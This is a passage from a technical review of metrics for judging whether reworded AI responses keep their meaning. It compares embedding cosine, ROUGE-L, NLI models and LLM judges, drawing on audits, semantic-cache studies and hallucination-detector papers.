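As described earlier, people usually reverse a sentence with a small edit but restate it in new words. Frias attributes AUROCs below 0.5 to this habit. The audit measured word overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number that occur in either. The index averaged about 0.72 for natural reversals and 0.06 for full restatements.

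To see how this affects an evaluation, Frias compared reversals in similar wording with paraphrases in different wording. One task was to judge whether two hypotheses are the same, and the other was to judge whether a rewritten instruction keeps its constraint. Frias tested seven encoders, two of them in two settings each, for a total of nine configurations. Across the 18 combinations of configuration and task, the AUROC was exactly 0.000 in 13 and at most 0.040 in the other five.

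Such a result is very unlikely to arise by chance, even though each combination had only ten reversals and ten paraphrases. There are 184,756 ways to choose which ten of the 20 pairs count as reversals, so if the scores are unrelated to the labels, the probability of a perfect separation in either direction is 2/184,756, or about 0.00001. That figure is too low, because each reversal shares its original sentence with one of the paraphrases. If labels can be swapped only between two pairs that share an original sentence, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arrangements, and the probability is 2/1,024, or about 0.002.

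An AUROC of 0 doesn't mean that the encoders ignore reversals, either. On this test, the opposite rule, rejecting every pair with a high cosine, would make no mistakes. That rule works here only because the test measured wording, and it would wrongly reject a response that kept its meaning in nearly the same words.

Frias also made this mistake, in an earlier comparison that did not equalize overlap. Reversing a sentence moved its embedding 2.6 to 10.3 times less than restating it in all 180 cases. This seemed to show that encoders cannot detect reversals, and Frias briefly treated it as a main finding. When overlap was equal, reversals moved the embedding more than restatements in 29 of 36 comparisons.

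### Separating the decision from the wording

The remedy is a 2×2 design with four versions of each original sentence. The earlier example, "The committee approved the budget on Monday", illustrates this, with each version's Jaccard overlap with the original in brackets.

| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | The committee passed the budget on Monday. (0.71) | On Monday the panel signed off on the spending plan. (0.27) |
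| Opposite decision | The committee rejected the budget on Monday. (0.71) | On Monday the panel threw out the spending plan. (0.27) |

The naive test compares "rejected the budget" with "signed off on the spending plan", so both the decision and the wording change. The balanced test compares "rejected" only with "passed", and "threw out" only with "signed off". Any difference in cosine similarity then can't come from the amount of word overlap.

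Frias built 40 pairs like this for each task, from ten original sentences, and matched the overlap without using an encoder. Such pairs are hard to write by hand. In Frias's first attempt, groups that should have had equal overlap averaged 0.721 and 0.520.

| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Naive: similar-worded reversals against different-worded paraphrases | 0.000 to 0.040 |
| Balanced: all nine configurations | 0.440 to 0.815 |
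| Balanced: the drift guard's configuration | 0.535 and 0.440 |
| Reversals against paraphrases, both in similar wording: best two encoders | 0.79 to 0.90 |
| Similar against different wording, same decision | 0.975 to 1.000 |

So embeddings carry some information about reversals, and the choice of encoder matters a lot. The two best were bge and mxbai. Bge belongs to the same family as the encoder that failed on Cao's polar bear example, but in that example the paraphrase changed more of the wording than the negation did. The drift guard's encoder performed at chance, and restoring its full-length vectors didn't help (0.490 and 0.550).

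Cosine appears to measure wording almost perfectly in the last row of the table because Frias built in a large gap in overlap. When the pairs differed in overlap by only 0.08 to 0.16, the figures fell to between 0.62 and 0.93.

The figures for decisions are also imprecise. Bge's best result, 0.90, has a 95% interval from 0.73 to 1.00, because each of the four cells has only ten pairs per task. Across all configurations and tasks, 8 of the 18 comparisons of reversals with paraphrases in similar wording were clearly above chance. One annotator labelled all the pairs, and a single language model generated the texts, which are short instructions about software and clinical work. The results seem sufficient to show that encoders differ, but not to rank them, and long responses might give quite different results.

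### Why one threshold was not enough

A good AUROC within each column of the design doesn't guarantee a usable threshold. Suppose an encoder gives these cosines:

| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Opposite decision | 0.93 | 0.68 |

The encoder ranks the pairs in each column correctly. A threshold of 0.95 works for similar wording and 0.72 works for different wording, but no single threshold classifies all four pairs correctly. At 0.95, the program rejects the faithful paraphrase, which scores 0.75. At 0.72, it accepts the reversal, which scores 0.93.

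In the audit, the best threshold for similar wording differed from the best one for different wording by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.264. Using a single threshold for both lowered balanced accuracy by 0.05 to 0.15. This loss is moderate, so a carefully tuned threshold with a strong encoder might still be somewhat useful on texts like these. The constants that developers ship did worse. Frias tried five (0.30, 0.40, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95) with every configuration and task, and balanced accuracy ranged from 0.450 to 0.700, with a median of 0.525.

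One of the programs Frias examined replaced the cosine with distance in a curved, "hyperbolic" space. For vectors of length 1, this leaves the ranking unchanged because the projection puts them all at the same distance from the centre. Switching to Euclidean distance also leaves the ranking of such vectors unchanged.

### Answer graders and caches

LlamaIndex's embedding-based answer grader can pass a wrong answer. In its documentation, *Embedding Similarity Evaluator*, "The sky is yellow" gets a cosine similarity of 0.918 against the reference answer "The sky is blue". The demonstration uses a threshold of 0.6, but the answer would also pass at the default of 0.8. The documentation warns that a high score does not mean an answer is correct, and that the score mostly reflects relevance.

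When Frias ran the grader at its default threshold, it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the encoder. It accepted right answers only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points more often. LangChain's filter is supposed to remove repetition, but when two documents disagreed, it dropped one of them 20% to 90% of the time. These tests used the audit's own texts, so they don't show how often the programs fail in ordinary use. Frias also inspected four of the programs' test suites and found no case in which two texts share their wording but differ in what they decide, which may be why developers haven't noticed these errors.

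Research on semantic caches uses far more data. It is less direct evidence, because a cache compares questions instead of responses. Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *vCache*, examined 45,000 matches and found that the cosines of correct and incorrect ones overlapped heavily. The slides for the same project, Sky Lab, UC Berkeley's *vCache*, give two examples. Requests to explain "Round Robin" and "Shortest Job First" scheduling, which are different methods, have a cosine above 0.92. The questions of where Roger Federer was born and in which town Federer grew up score only a little above 0.75. (A strict judge would say that those two questions differ as well.)

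The worst case is a stream of requests that look alike but all need different answers. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested GPTCache on 10,000 synthetic prompts with no exact repeats, and every stored answer it returned was wrong.

Baral, Ralev and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching*, tested nine encoders, including a full-length version of the drift guard's encoder, on 74,265 sentence pairs. Several of the researchers work at Redis, which makes semantic caches. The team argues that developers choose encoders by how well the encoders rank pairs, but should look at how often the cache returns a right answer. Their measure is the area under a curve that plots the share of returned answers that are right against the share of questions that the cache answers.

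Even a perfect encoder can't reach 1 on this measure. If a share p of the questions has a valid match, a perfect cache makes no mistakes until it has answered that share. After that every further answer is wrong, so when it has answered a share c of the questions, only p/c of its answers are right. The area is therefore

p + ∫ₚ¹ (p/c) dc = p(1 − ln p)

In this experiment p = 0.45, so the maximum is 0.809. The nine encoders scored between 0.354 and 0.445, and the drift guard's encoder scored 0.373.

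Baral and colleagues' measure covers every possible threshold and doesn't change when the scale is stretched or compressed, so they can't be quite right to attribute much of the shortfall to scores that lie in the wrong place relative to the threshold. The cache also had to pick the best of 50 candidates, and they counted its choice as wrong unless it was the labelled partner, even if another stored sentence meant the same. A perturbation study avoids that source of error because the two texts are already paired, so the low scores they report shouldn't be read as error rates for paired texts.

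### Attempts at repair

Frias tried two repairs and reports an earlier test of a third. Frias took the parameters for the first two from the balanced 2×2 pairs and kept them fixed when applying those repairs to the drift guard's rewrites.

| Repair | Measure | Development set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to the encoder mxbai | balanced accuracy | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Combine the cosine with word overlap | balanced accuracy | 0.750 | 0.533 |
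| Replace the cosine with an NLI model | AUROC | 0.831 | 0.533 |

Mxbai had been one of the two best encoders at matched overlap. It failed here because the drift guard's rewrites are not matched for overlap. Most of the broken rewrites keep the original wording, and many of the faithful ones change it.

The correction for overlap, a logistic regression that used the cosine and the Jaccard index to estimate whether the meaning had survived, was meant to solve that problem, and Frias had predicted in writing that it would. On the development set, the faithful rewrites had overlaps between 0.11 and 0.50, while the broken ones averaged about 0.65. On the held-out set, the faithful ones ranged from 0.06 to 0.79, so overlap was a much worse guide. The balanced accuracy of 0.750 was also fragile, because the development set has only five faithful rewrites and a different verdict on one of them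 changes the score by 0.10.

The NLI model's result on the held-out set is less conclusive than it looks, because the 95% interval runs from 0.36 to 0.71. NLI models have done better on other data, such as the reversed legal sentences in *LexFlip*. How well they agree with human labels is a separate question.

Schroeder and colleagues keep the cosine but give each stored question its own threshold. Their system, vCache, models the chance that a stored answer is correct as

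P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(s − t)))

where s is the cosine, t is the threshold for that question and γ sets how sharply the chance rises around it. When the system is unsure, it asks the LLM for a new answer, checks whether it matches the stored one, and uses the result to improve its estimates of t and γ. In their experiments this kept errors below a limit set by the user, and at best produced 26 times fewer errors than fixed thresholds did.

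The method needs many labelled comparisons with the same text, which a perturbation study could supply if it had hundreds of variants of one response, but not if it had only one variant of each. The formula also assumes that a higher cosine makes a correct match more likely (γ is always positive). On the drift guard's rewrites, a higher cosine made a correct match less likely, so vCache would probably have to call the LLM nearly every time.

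Another option is to use the cosine only as a first filter and check the details by rule. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) describes a cache for business questions, in which questions that differ only in time period often have a cosine above 0.95. In the test, 54 questions matched a stored answer and 146 did not. The cosine filter passed all 146 and rejected 7 of the 54, so the cosine alone would have had a balanced accuracy of (47/54 + 0)/2 = 0.44. Fixed rules then compared details such as dates and rejected all 146.

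Rules like these suit the changes in quantity that the drift guard handled badly, because a program can extract "10 mg" and "100 mg" and compare them. They are much harder to write for free text, where the same fact can be worded in many ways.

Frias suggests having a model judge each pair, but only for kinds of change that it has been shown to catch. The audit didn't test any LLM judge, but going by the experiments on single sentences, one would very likely catch "administer" in place of "withhold". It is less certain to catch an obligation weakened from "must" to "should", because the judge in *LexFlip* only partly penalised the larger change from "must" to "may".

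## Agreement with human labels, and results that change with the score

Frias's audit relied on one person's labels for a small set of short texts. Larger sets of human labels exist, but most are for answers to factual questions. A person reads the question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decides whether the model's answer is right. With the original response as the reference answer, this is close to the test a perturbation study needs.

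### What carries over from graded answers

A reference answer is often a single name or date, while the model may reply with a full sentence. An original response and its perturbed version are usually closer in length, so errors caused by unequal length should be less common in perturbation studies.

Graders also tend to ignore additions. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, told annotators to mark an answer correct if it contained a reference answer, and not to check its other claims unless they were nonsensical. A perturbation study counts an invented extra claim as a change, so it should reject some of the long answers that ROUGE-L wrongly rejects in these experiments.

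Wrong answers to factual questions mostly name the wrong person, place or date, and often share few words with the reference. They rarely differ from it by only a minimal edit, such as "approved" to "rejected". Graded answers are therefore better evidence about false alarms than about missed changes in meaning.

### Two hundred answers checked by people

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines research on hallucination detectors, which are meant to predict when a model's answer is false. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are false, and many use ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 to decide.

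The paper compared this rule with a GPT-4o-mini judge on 200 answers from Mistral 7B to questions people had typed into Google. Three people labelled each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and refusals counted as incorrect. The annotators agreed well (Cohen's kappa 0.80).

The paper reports precision (the share of flagged answers that people also called wrong), recall (the share of wrong answers that were flagged) and F1. Only one set of whole numbers out of 200 fits those figures:

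| | GPT-4o-mini judge | ROUGE-L at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 70 | 3 | 3 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 130 | 24 | 100 |
| F1 | 0.832 | 0.565 |
| Cohen's kappa with people | 0.723 | 0.142 |

ROUGE-L and the LLM judge each accepted three wrong answers. They differed only in how many right answers they rejected. ROUGE-L rejected 77% of them and the judge rejected 18%. ROUGE-L has the opposite problem with minimal edits, where it accepts nearly everything.

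The researchers deliberately chose cases where ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so these aren't general accuracy rates. The sample can't consist entirely of disagreements, though an appendix describes it that way. If two yes-or-no methods always disagreed, exactly one would be right each time, and their accuracies would add up to 100%. These add up to 135% (86.5% for the judge and 48.5% for ROUGE-L). The counts are consistent with between 76 and 130 disagreements. Both methods would probably do better on a random sample, especially ROUGE-L.

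### How answer length lowers ROUGE-L

Suppose a model's answer has n words and contains the whole m-word reference. The longest common subsequence is then m words long, and

ROUGE-L = 2m/(m + n)

An answer of length n can have a ROUGE-L F1 score above a threshold t only if n is less than m(2 − t)/t, where m is the length of the reference. At a threshold of 0.3, the answer can be at most about 5.7 times as long as the reference.

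*The Illusion of Progress* gives an example in which the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and the reference answer is "1813". The model replied, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." Only one of its 12 words matches the reference, so the reply scores 2/13, or 0.15, and ROUGE-L counts it as wrong. The paper found that this was ROUGE-L's most common type of error.

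Ilia and Aziz's survey of the field includes studies with ROUGE thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The formula shows how much that choice matters:

| Threshold | Longest passing answer, one-word reference | Longest passing answer, two-word reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 words | 37 words |
| 0.3 | 5 words | 11 words |
| 0.5 | 2 words | 5 words |
| 0.7 | 1 word | 3 words |

In the experiments, answers of more than 100 tokens always scored below 0.3, whether or not they were right. This fits the formula, under which a 100-word answer can reach 0.3 only if the reference has at least 18 words.

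Short answers can cause the opposite error. When the model's answer for a season of *Grey's Anatomy* was "23 episodes" and the reference answer was "24 episodes", ROUGE-L was 0.5, so the wrong answer passed.

A perturbed response that keeps every word of the original in order and adds an equal number of new words has a ROUGE-L F1 score of 2/3. It would pass at a threshold of 0.3 and fail at 0.7, regardless of what the added words said.

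### Hallucination detectors with two sets of labels

*The Illusion of Progress* then tested six detectors on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to three sets of questions. It measured each detector's AUROC twice, first using ROUGE-L to label answers right or wrong, then using the GPT-4o-mini judge. A high AUROC means the detector usually gives wrong answers higher suspicion scores than right ones.

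Perplexity measures how improbable the model found its own words. Semantic entropy samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. Length-normalised entropy measures uncertainty over words, adjusted for length. Eigenscore, eRank and LogDet measure the spread of the model's internal vectors. The averages over the three sets of questions were:

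| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |

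The top-ranked detector depended on how the answers were labelled. With ROUGE-L labels, eRank came first for Llama and Eigenscore for Mistral, but with judge labels, semantic entropy came first for both.

The paper's headline result, a drop of "up to 45.9%", refers to perplexity on Mistral's answers to the Google questions, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The fall of 0.268 is 45.9% of the lower figure but only 31.5% of the starting figure. Neither percentage conveys the size of the loss very well, because guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. Perplexity's lead over guessing shrank from 0.352 to 0.084, so it lost about three quarters of its apparent usefulness.

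The paper's conclusion that performance dropped steeply "across all methods" is too strong. On Llama's answers, three of the six detectors did slightly or clearly better with judge labels than with ROUGE-L labels. The judge's labels also contain errors, so the AUROC figures based on them aren't exact either. But the judge agreed with people much more closely than ROUGE-L did, at least on the 200 checked answers.

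### Length and repetition tests

If ROUGE-L labels mostly reflect length, then length alone should predict them well. The paper tested this with a simple "detector" that measures only the length of an answer and flags long answers as suspicious. On Mistral's answers, it reached an average AUROC of 0.908 with ROUGE-L labels, higher than any of the six real detectors. With judge labels, its AUROC fell to 0.644.

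Length still predicted the judge's labels somewhat, because wrong answers tended to be longer. When the prompt included five worked examples, the average length of several sampled answers scored 0.713 for Mistral, better than every real detector except semantic entropy (0.732). The judge may also have a length bias, but it rejected few right answers in the human check, which suggests that any such bias is much weaker than ROUGE-L's.

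In another test, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds length but no information. The AUROC with ROUGE-L labels went up each time:

| Questions | No repetition | Repeated once | Repeated twice | Repeated four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google questions | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

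The ROUGE-L formula may explain this. A right answer three times as long as its reference scores 2/(1 + 3) = 0.5 and passes. Repeating the answer once doubles its length and lowers its score to 2/(1 + 6) = 0.29, so ROUGE-L labels it wrong. As more right answers fail because of their length, any detector that tracks length can predict the labels more easily.

### A prompt that helped or hurt, depending on the score

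The worked examples in the prompt had very short answers, such as "Paris" and "Seven", and the models imitated them. The paper lists how many answers each method counted as correct, though it doesn't discuss how differently the two judge the effect of the examples:

| Model and prompt | Google questions: ROUGE-L / judge | SQuAD: ROUGE-L / judge | TriviaQA: ROUGE-L / judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no examples | 7.8% / 39.0% | 5.8% / 25.3% | 29.0% / 64.8% |
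| Mistral, five examples | 20.9% / 35.8% | 16.0% / 22.6% | 53.8% / 69.7% |
| Llama, no examples | 24.2% / 43.2% | 20.2% / 25.0% | 58.8% / 71.1% |
| Llama, five examples | 28.1% / 29.2% | 22.0% / 18.3% | 63.7% / 69.4% |

The examples made both models more accurate on all three sets of questions when ROUGE-L scored the answers, but less accurate in five of the six cases when the judge scored them. On the Google questions, Mistral's accuracy nearly tripled by ROUGE-L but fell slightly by the judge's scores.

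Part of Llama's decline came from refusals, which rose from 139 to 692 out of 3,610 on the Google questions. Mistral's refusals rose much less, and most of its apparent improvement seems to come from shorter answers.

A researcher running a perturbation study could easily make the same mistake. If a change to the prompt makes a model's answers longer, ROUGE-L will fall even if every answer still means the same, and the researcher may conclude that the model is inconsistent.

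### ROUGE, BERTScore and NLI against the judge

Replacing ROUGE with a score that uses embeddings did not solve the problem. *The Illusion of Progress* measured how well five scores ranked answers the judge had accepted above answers it had rejected. BERTScore is related to embedding similarity, but it matches the words of two texts using a vector for each word instead of one vector for each text. SummaC uses an NLI model, and UniEval is a model trained to grade text. The AUROC figures are averages over the three sets of questions.

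| Score | Llama, no examples | Llama, five examples | Mistral, no examples | Mistral, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.878 | 0.921 | 0.825 | 0.878 |
| UniEval | 0.830 | 0.933 | 0.706 | 0.801 |
| SummaC | 0.782 | 0.776 | 0.778 | 0.795 |
| BERTScore | 0.769 | 0.848 | 0.730 | 0.770 |
| BLEU | 0.624 | 0.536 | 0.682 | 0.627 |

ROUGE beat BERTScore in all four columns and came first in three. It ranks answers fairly well, so much of its disagreement with the human labels must come from the threshold of 0.3. A lower threshold would accept more of the long correct answers.

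The comparison uses a judge's labels, so it can't show which score agrees best with people. It also favours ROUGE because many right answers repeat the reference word for word. For example, "1813" and "published in 1813" share the key word.

NLI models are attractive because they are much smaller and cheaper to run than LLM judges. SummaC's results were steady but unimpressive. However, its developers designed it to check summaries, and another sentence can't entail a bare answer such as "1813" without the question it answers. Frias tried replacing the drift guard's cosine with an NLI model, but this also failed on the held-out rewrites. Neither result rules out using NLI to compare two complete responses, but a researcher would need to test it on those responses.

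### All three scores against human labels

Ilia and Aziz tested ROUGE-L, embedding similarity and LLM judges on the same 1,200 answers. They collected the answers by giving three sets of 100 factual questions, some of them ambiguous, to four models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. One researcher labelled every answer, and the other relabelled a sixth of them. Their labels agreed with a kappa of 0.88 on one set and 0.75 on the other.

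For Llama 8B's answers to the TriviaQA questions, they grouped some of the scores by how well their decisions matched the human labels:

- **Good:** GPT-5.4-mini as a judge, Llama 3.1 8B as a judge, and ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.1.
- **Medium:** ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3, and shared words regardless of order with a threshold of 0.2.
- **Bad:** an exact match with the reference, and BLEU with a threshold of 0.6.

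Lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 was enough to put ROUGE-L in the same group as the LLM judges. With a one-word reference, the lower threshold raises the longest acceptable answer from 5 words to 18. But a threshold of 0.1 would be useless for edited responses, since a response could still pass with nearly nine tenths of its words replaced.

The ranking of the scoring methods varied between models and question sets. LLM judges generally did well, as did embedding similarity with a suitable threshold. Embeddings did better here than on reversals, probably because a wrong answer usually names something else entirely. The encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, only has to tell one name from another and doesn't have to detect a "not".

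### How labelling errors change a ranking

Ilia and Aziz also examined how label errors affect a study's conclusions. They compared seven measures of a model's confidence, including the probability of its answer, the spread of several sampled answers, and a confidence figure the model outputs. A good measure assigns higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. They ranked the seven by AUROC, first using human labels and then using labels from each automatic score.

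The ranks below are averaged over the 12 combinations, where 1 is the highest rank and 7 the lowest. "Good" scores had an F1 above 0.7 against the human labels, "medium" scores were between 0.3 and 0.7, and "bad" scores were below 0.3. One combination had no medium scores.

| Labels from | Average rank of the best measure | Average rank of the worst measure | Change in AUROC, best measure | Change in AUROC, worst measure |
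|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good scores | 1.7 | 6.2 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Medium scores | 3.1 | 4.9 | −0.09 | +0.04 |
| Bad scores | 4.4 | 4.1 | −0.12 | +0.12 |

With bad labels, the true worst measure ranked slightly higher, on average, than the true best. In a random order, both would have an average rank of 4.

Ilia and Aziz stress that labelling errors hurt the best measures most. Some of this is simple arithmetic. Let A be a measure's AUROC with human labels. Of the answers that a score labels right, let a be the share that really are right, and of those it labels wrong, let b be the share that really are right. If the labelling errors have nothing to do with the model's confidence, the measured AUROC is

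A′ = 0.5 + (a − b)(A − 0.5)

If a is 0.9 and b is 0.2, an AUROC of 0.92 falls to 0.79, while an AUROC of 0.69 falls only to 0.63. The better measure drops more because its AUROC starts further above 0.5, the chance level, but it still ranks first. Random errors shrink the differences between measures but don't reverse them, except by chance in a small sample.

So random labelling errors can't explain the reversals. They also can't raise an AUROC that is already above 0.5, yet bad labels raised the worst measure's AUROC by 0.12 on average. The labelling errors must have been related to what the confidence measures were tracking.

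Qwen 7B's answers to the TriviaQA questions are an extreme case. Bad labels raised the average AUROC of predictive entropy, the worst measure, from 0.67 to 0.96. Ilia and Aziz estimated predictive entropy by sampling ten answers and counting how often each exact wording occurred. A model is much more likely to repeat a two-word answer exactly than a long sentence, so it tends to look more confident when its answers are short. Short answers are also more likely to match the reference exactly. Predictive entropy and exact match would therefore favour the same answers even if neither had much to do with whether those answers were correct. Ilia and Aziz didn't test this explanation for the Qwen result, but they cite earlier work that found that answer length distorts both confidence measures and automatic labels.

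Even scores with an F1 of 0.8 to 0.9 could produce noticeably different rankings. Each score was wrong about different answers. On Llama 8B's answers to the TriviaQA questions, ROUGE-L's mistakes seemed to count against the model's self-reported confidence, while GPT-5.4-mini's seemed to count against the answer's probability.

A perturbation study faces the same risk when it compares models. If one model rewords its answers more than another, a score that penalises rewording will make that model look less consistent. Two scores could then rank the models differently even if their overall accuracy is the same. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend checking on a sample of the study's own data whether human labels give the same final ranking as the score. In their study, just 100 labels per combination were enough to tell good scores from bad ones.

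### Lists of short facts

The gap between an LLM judge and word overlap is much smaller when answers are short names. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) asked models for lists of three to ten facts, such as the songs by Bruno Mars that received a certain nomination. A program pairs each item in the model's list with the most similar item in the reference list, using ROUGE-1, which counts shared words in any order. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, then marks each pair as correct or incorrect.

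People graded 3,313 items from three models by the same criteria:

| Method | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B judge | 92.8% | 0.793 |
| ROUGE-1 of at least 0.5 | 89.3% | 0.735 |

The judge was better by only about 116 of 3,313 items. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran point out that names, dates and titles are rarely paraphrased. Sometimes they are, though, as when a model writes "NE Patriots" and the reference has "New England Patriots". The two share one word, so ROUGE-1 is 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4, and the threshold rejects a correct item.

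The list format also removes most of the length problem. A program separates the items before scoring them, so an introduction or an extra item doesn't lower the score of a correct one. This is similar to checking a response one claim at a time, except that the model has already split the response into items.

In a separate test, embedding similarity replaced ROUGE-1 for pairing the items, and the overall results changed by less than 0.002. This shows only that the matching items were easy to find, and the ROUGE-1 pairings were right 99.7% of the time. The LLM judge still decided whether each item was correct, so the test doesn't show that embeddings can make that decision.

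The choice of judge made little difference either. Qwen 3.5 4B, a far smaller judge, regraded one model's answers to all 9,045 questions, and its scores ranked them almost identically (rank correlation 0.97). A small judge may be enough for short facts with a reference, but this result is little evidence of whether it could detect a weakened "must" in a long response.

### Judges that group responses by meaning

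One check, in *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), compares a model's responses with each other, which is closer to a perturbation study than grading against a reference is. In the paper's test, a text-only model must answer a question about a picture by asking a vision model questions. The vision model answers each question five times. The program picks one reply at random, and an LLM judge counts how many of the five mean the same as that one.

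Nguyen and colleagues compared the judge's counts with human counts. The two matched exactly 66% of the time and were within one of each other 91% of the time. The quadratic weighted kappa was 0.79. This kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a difference of 4 gets 16 times the weight of a difference of 1. It can therefore be high even when a third of the judge's counts differ from the human ones.

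A judge can have an exact match rate of 66% even if it is right much more often on individual comparisons. Each count depends on comparing the chosen reply with four others. If the judge decided each comparison independently and was right 90% of the time, it would get all four right in 0.9⁴, or 66%, of cases.

The average error of 0.49 is more worrying. A quarter of the counts were off by exactly one, which accounts for 0.25. The remaining 9% must account for the other 0.24, so they were off by about 2.7 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. The judge was usually right or off by one, but when it was off by more, it often misjudged most of the group. A single mistake about whether two descriptions are equivalent could cause this, because the five replies often repeat the same few wordings.

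These are totals rather than decisions about individual pairs, so errors can cancel out. A judge that wrongly accepts one reply and wrongly rejects another still gets the right total.

### Headlines on a five-point scale

The five headline pairs below show how much a judge's scores and ROUGE-L can differ on whole sentences. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what they had learned from extra training. In one experiment, a model learned from 100 news stories about the same event and then had to produce the headline, which it had never seen. An o4-mini judge rated how closely its headline matched the true one, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical).

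They give one example of each score. ROUGE-L can be worked out by hand:

| True headline | Model's headline | Judge | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dragon boat race thrills crowds in Vancouver | The race draws over 10,000 spectators | 5 | 8/28 = 0.29 |
| Online STEM certificates change how employers assess applicants | Employers accept a record number of STEM certificates | 4 | 10/30 = 0.33 |
| Officials move library money to road repairs | Officials delay road repairs after money is moved | 3 | 8/27 = 0.30 |
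| Campaigners get armed officers removed from schools | Campaigners get school uniforms removed | 2 | 18/28 = 0.64 |
| European folk dances revive in North American cities | European cities take up gardening | 1 | 6/26 = 0.23 |

(The table shortens the headlines, but the ROUGE-L scores are for the full versions.)

The pair about armed officers and uniforms has by far the highest ROUGE-L score because both headlines begin with the same eight words, but the judge gave it only a 2. The other four pairs have nearly identical ROUGE-L scores, although the judge's scores for them range from 1 to 5.

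However, a top score from the judge doesn't mean that each text entails the other. The scale allows a 5 when only "minor details" differ, and the true headline about the race doesn't mention the 10,000 spectators in the other version. A perturbation study that required a 5 would therefore still accept an invented figure. The third pair reverses where the money went, but the judge still gave it a middling score because the two texts share a theme.

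The choice of threshold on the judge's scale also affects one of the study's comparisons. Goel and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one, in which the model writes a news story and o4-mini summarises it as a headline. For the model Gemma 3 4B, with 100 headlines each:

| | Their method | Summary of a generated story |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 4.56 | 4.11 |
| Scored 5 | 66% | 25% |
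| Scored 4 or 5 | 91% | 90% |

Goel and colleagues' method is far better if only a score of 5 counts as a success, but the two methods are practically tied if a 4 (same main idea) is enough. They explain that the generated stories contain extra details, which sometimes end up in the summary. So the result depends on whether an added detail counts as a difference.

Their larger result doesn't depend on the threshold. When they asked the model which headline it had learned, all 100 replies scored 1, so no sensible threshold would make asking look as good as their method.

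### When the choice of score matters most

Unequal length is the clearest sign that ROUGE-L may be unreliable. The gap between ROUGE-L and the judge was widest for Mistral without worked examples, when its answers were longest relative to the references. The gap shrank for both models once the prompt encouraged short answers. A researcher can check for this problem without labels by comparing the lengths of the original and perturbed responses.

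How well ROUGE works also depends on how much the wording can vary. List items can be worded in only a few ways, so ROUGE-1 did nearly as well as the judge on them. Headlines can describe the same event in many ways, and ROUGE-L was little help there. Regenerated responses are more like headlines because their wording can vary widely. Directly edited responses vary little in wording, but ROUGE-L still misses reversals of meaning among them.

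The share of changed pairs can widen or hide a gap even when the scores themselves behave in the same way. In the check of 200 answers, ROUGE-L and the judge both caught 96% of wrong answers, but ROUGE-L accepted only 23% of right ones and the judge 82%. With those rates, accuracy would depend on the mix as follows:

| Share of wrong answers | ROUGE-L accuracy | Judge accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
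| 10% | 30% | 83% | 53 points |
| 35% (as in the sample) | 49% | 87% | 38 points |
| 90% | 88% | 94% | 6 points |

Most of the list items that people graded in *ListQA* were wrong, which probably helped to make its gap small.

With minimal edits, ROUGE-L can instead look better than a judge if few of the pairs have changed meaning. Suppose ROUGE-L accepts every pair in a set of lightly edited responses, while a judge correctly labels 90% of the changed pairs and 90% of the unchanged ones. If half the pairs have changed meaning, ROUGE-L is right 50% of the time and the judge 90%. If only 5% have changed, ROUGE-L is right 95% of the time and the judge still 90%, even though ROUGE-L catches none of the changes.

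## Whether a judge gives the same verdict twice

ROUGE-L gives the same pair of texts the same score every time. Embedding similarity does too, apart from tiny rounding differences, as long as the encoder's weights and software stay fixed. An LLM judge may give a different verdict each time, because it normally picks each token at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model should always choose the most likely token, but the output of models run on a company's servers can still vary.

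### Scoring the same text ten times

Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) measured how much a judge's scores vary between runs for *MÖVE*, a benchmark of language models for German public administration. They had GPT-4o mini score 200 items per task ten times, with a temperature of zero and a fixed random seed. The scores still changed, but the 95% intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1.

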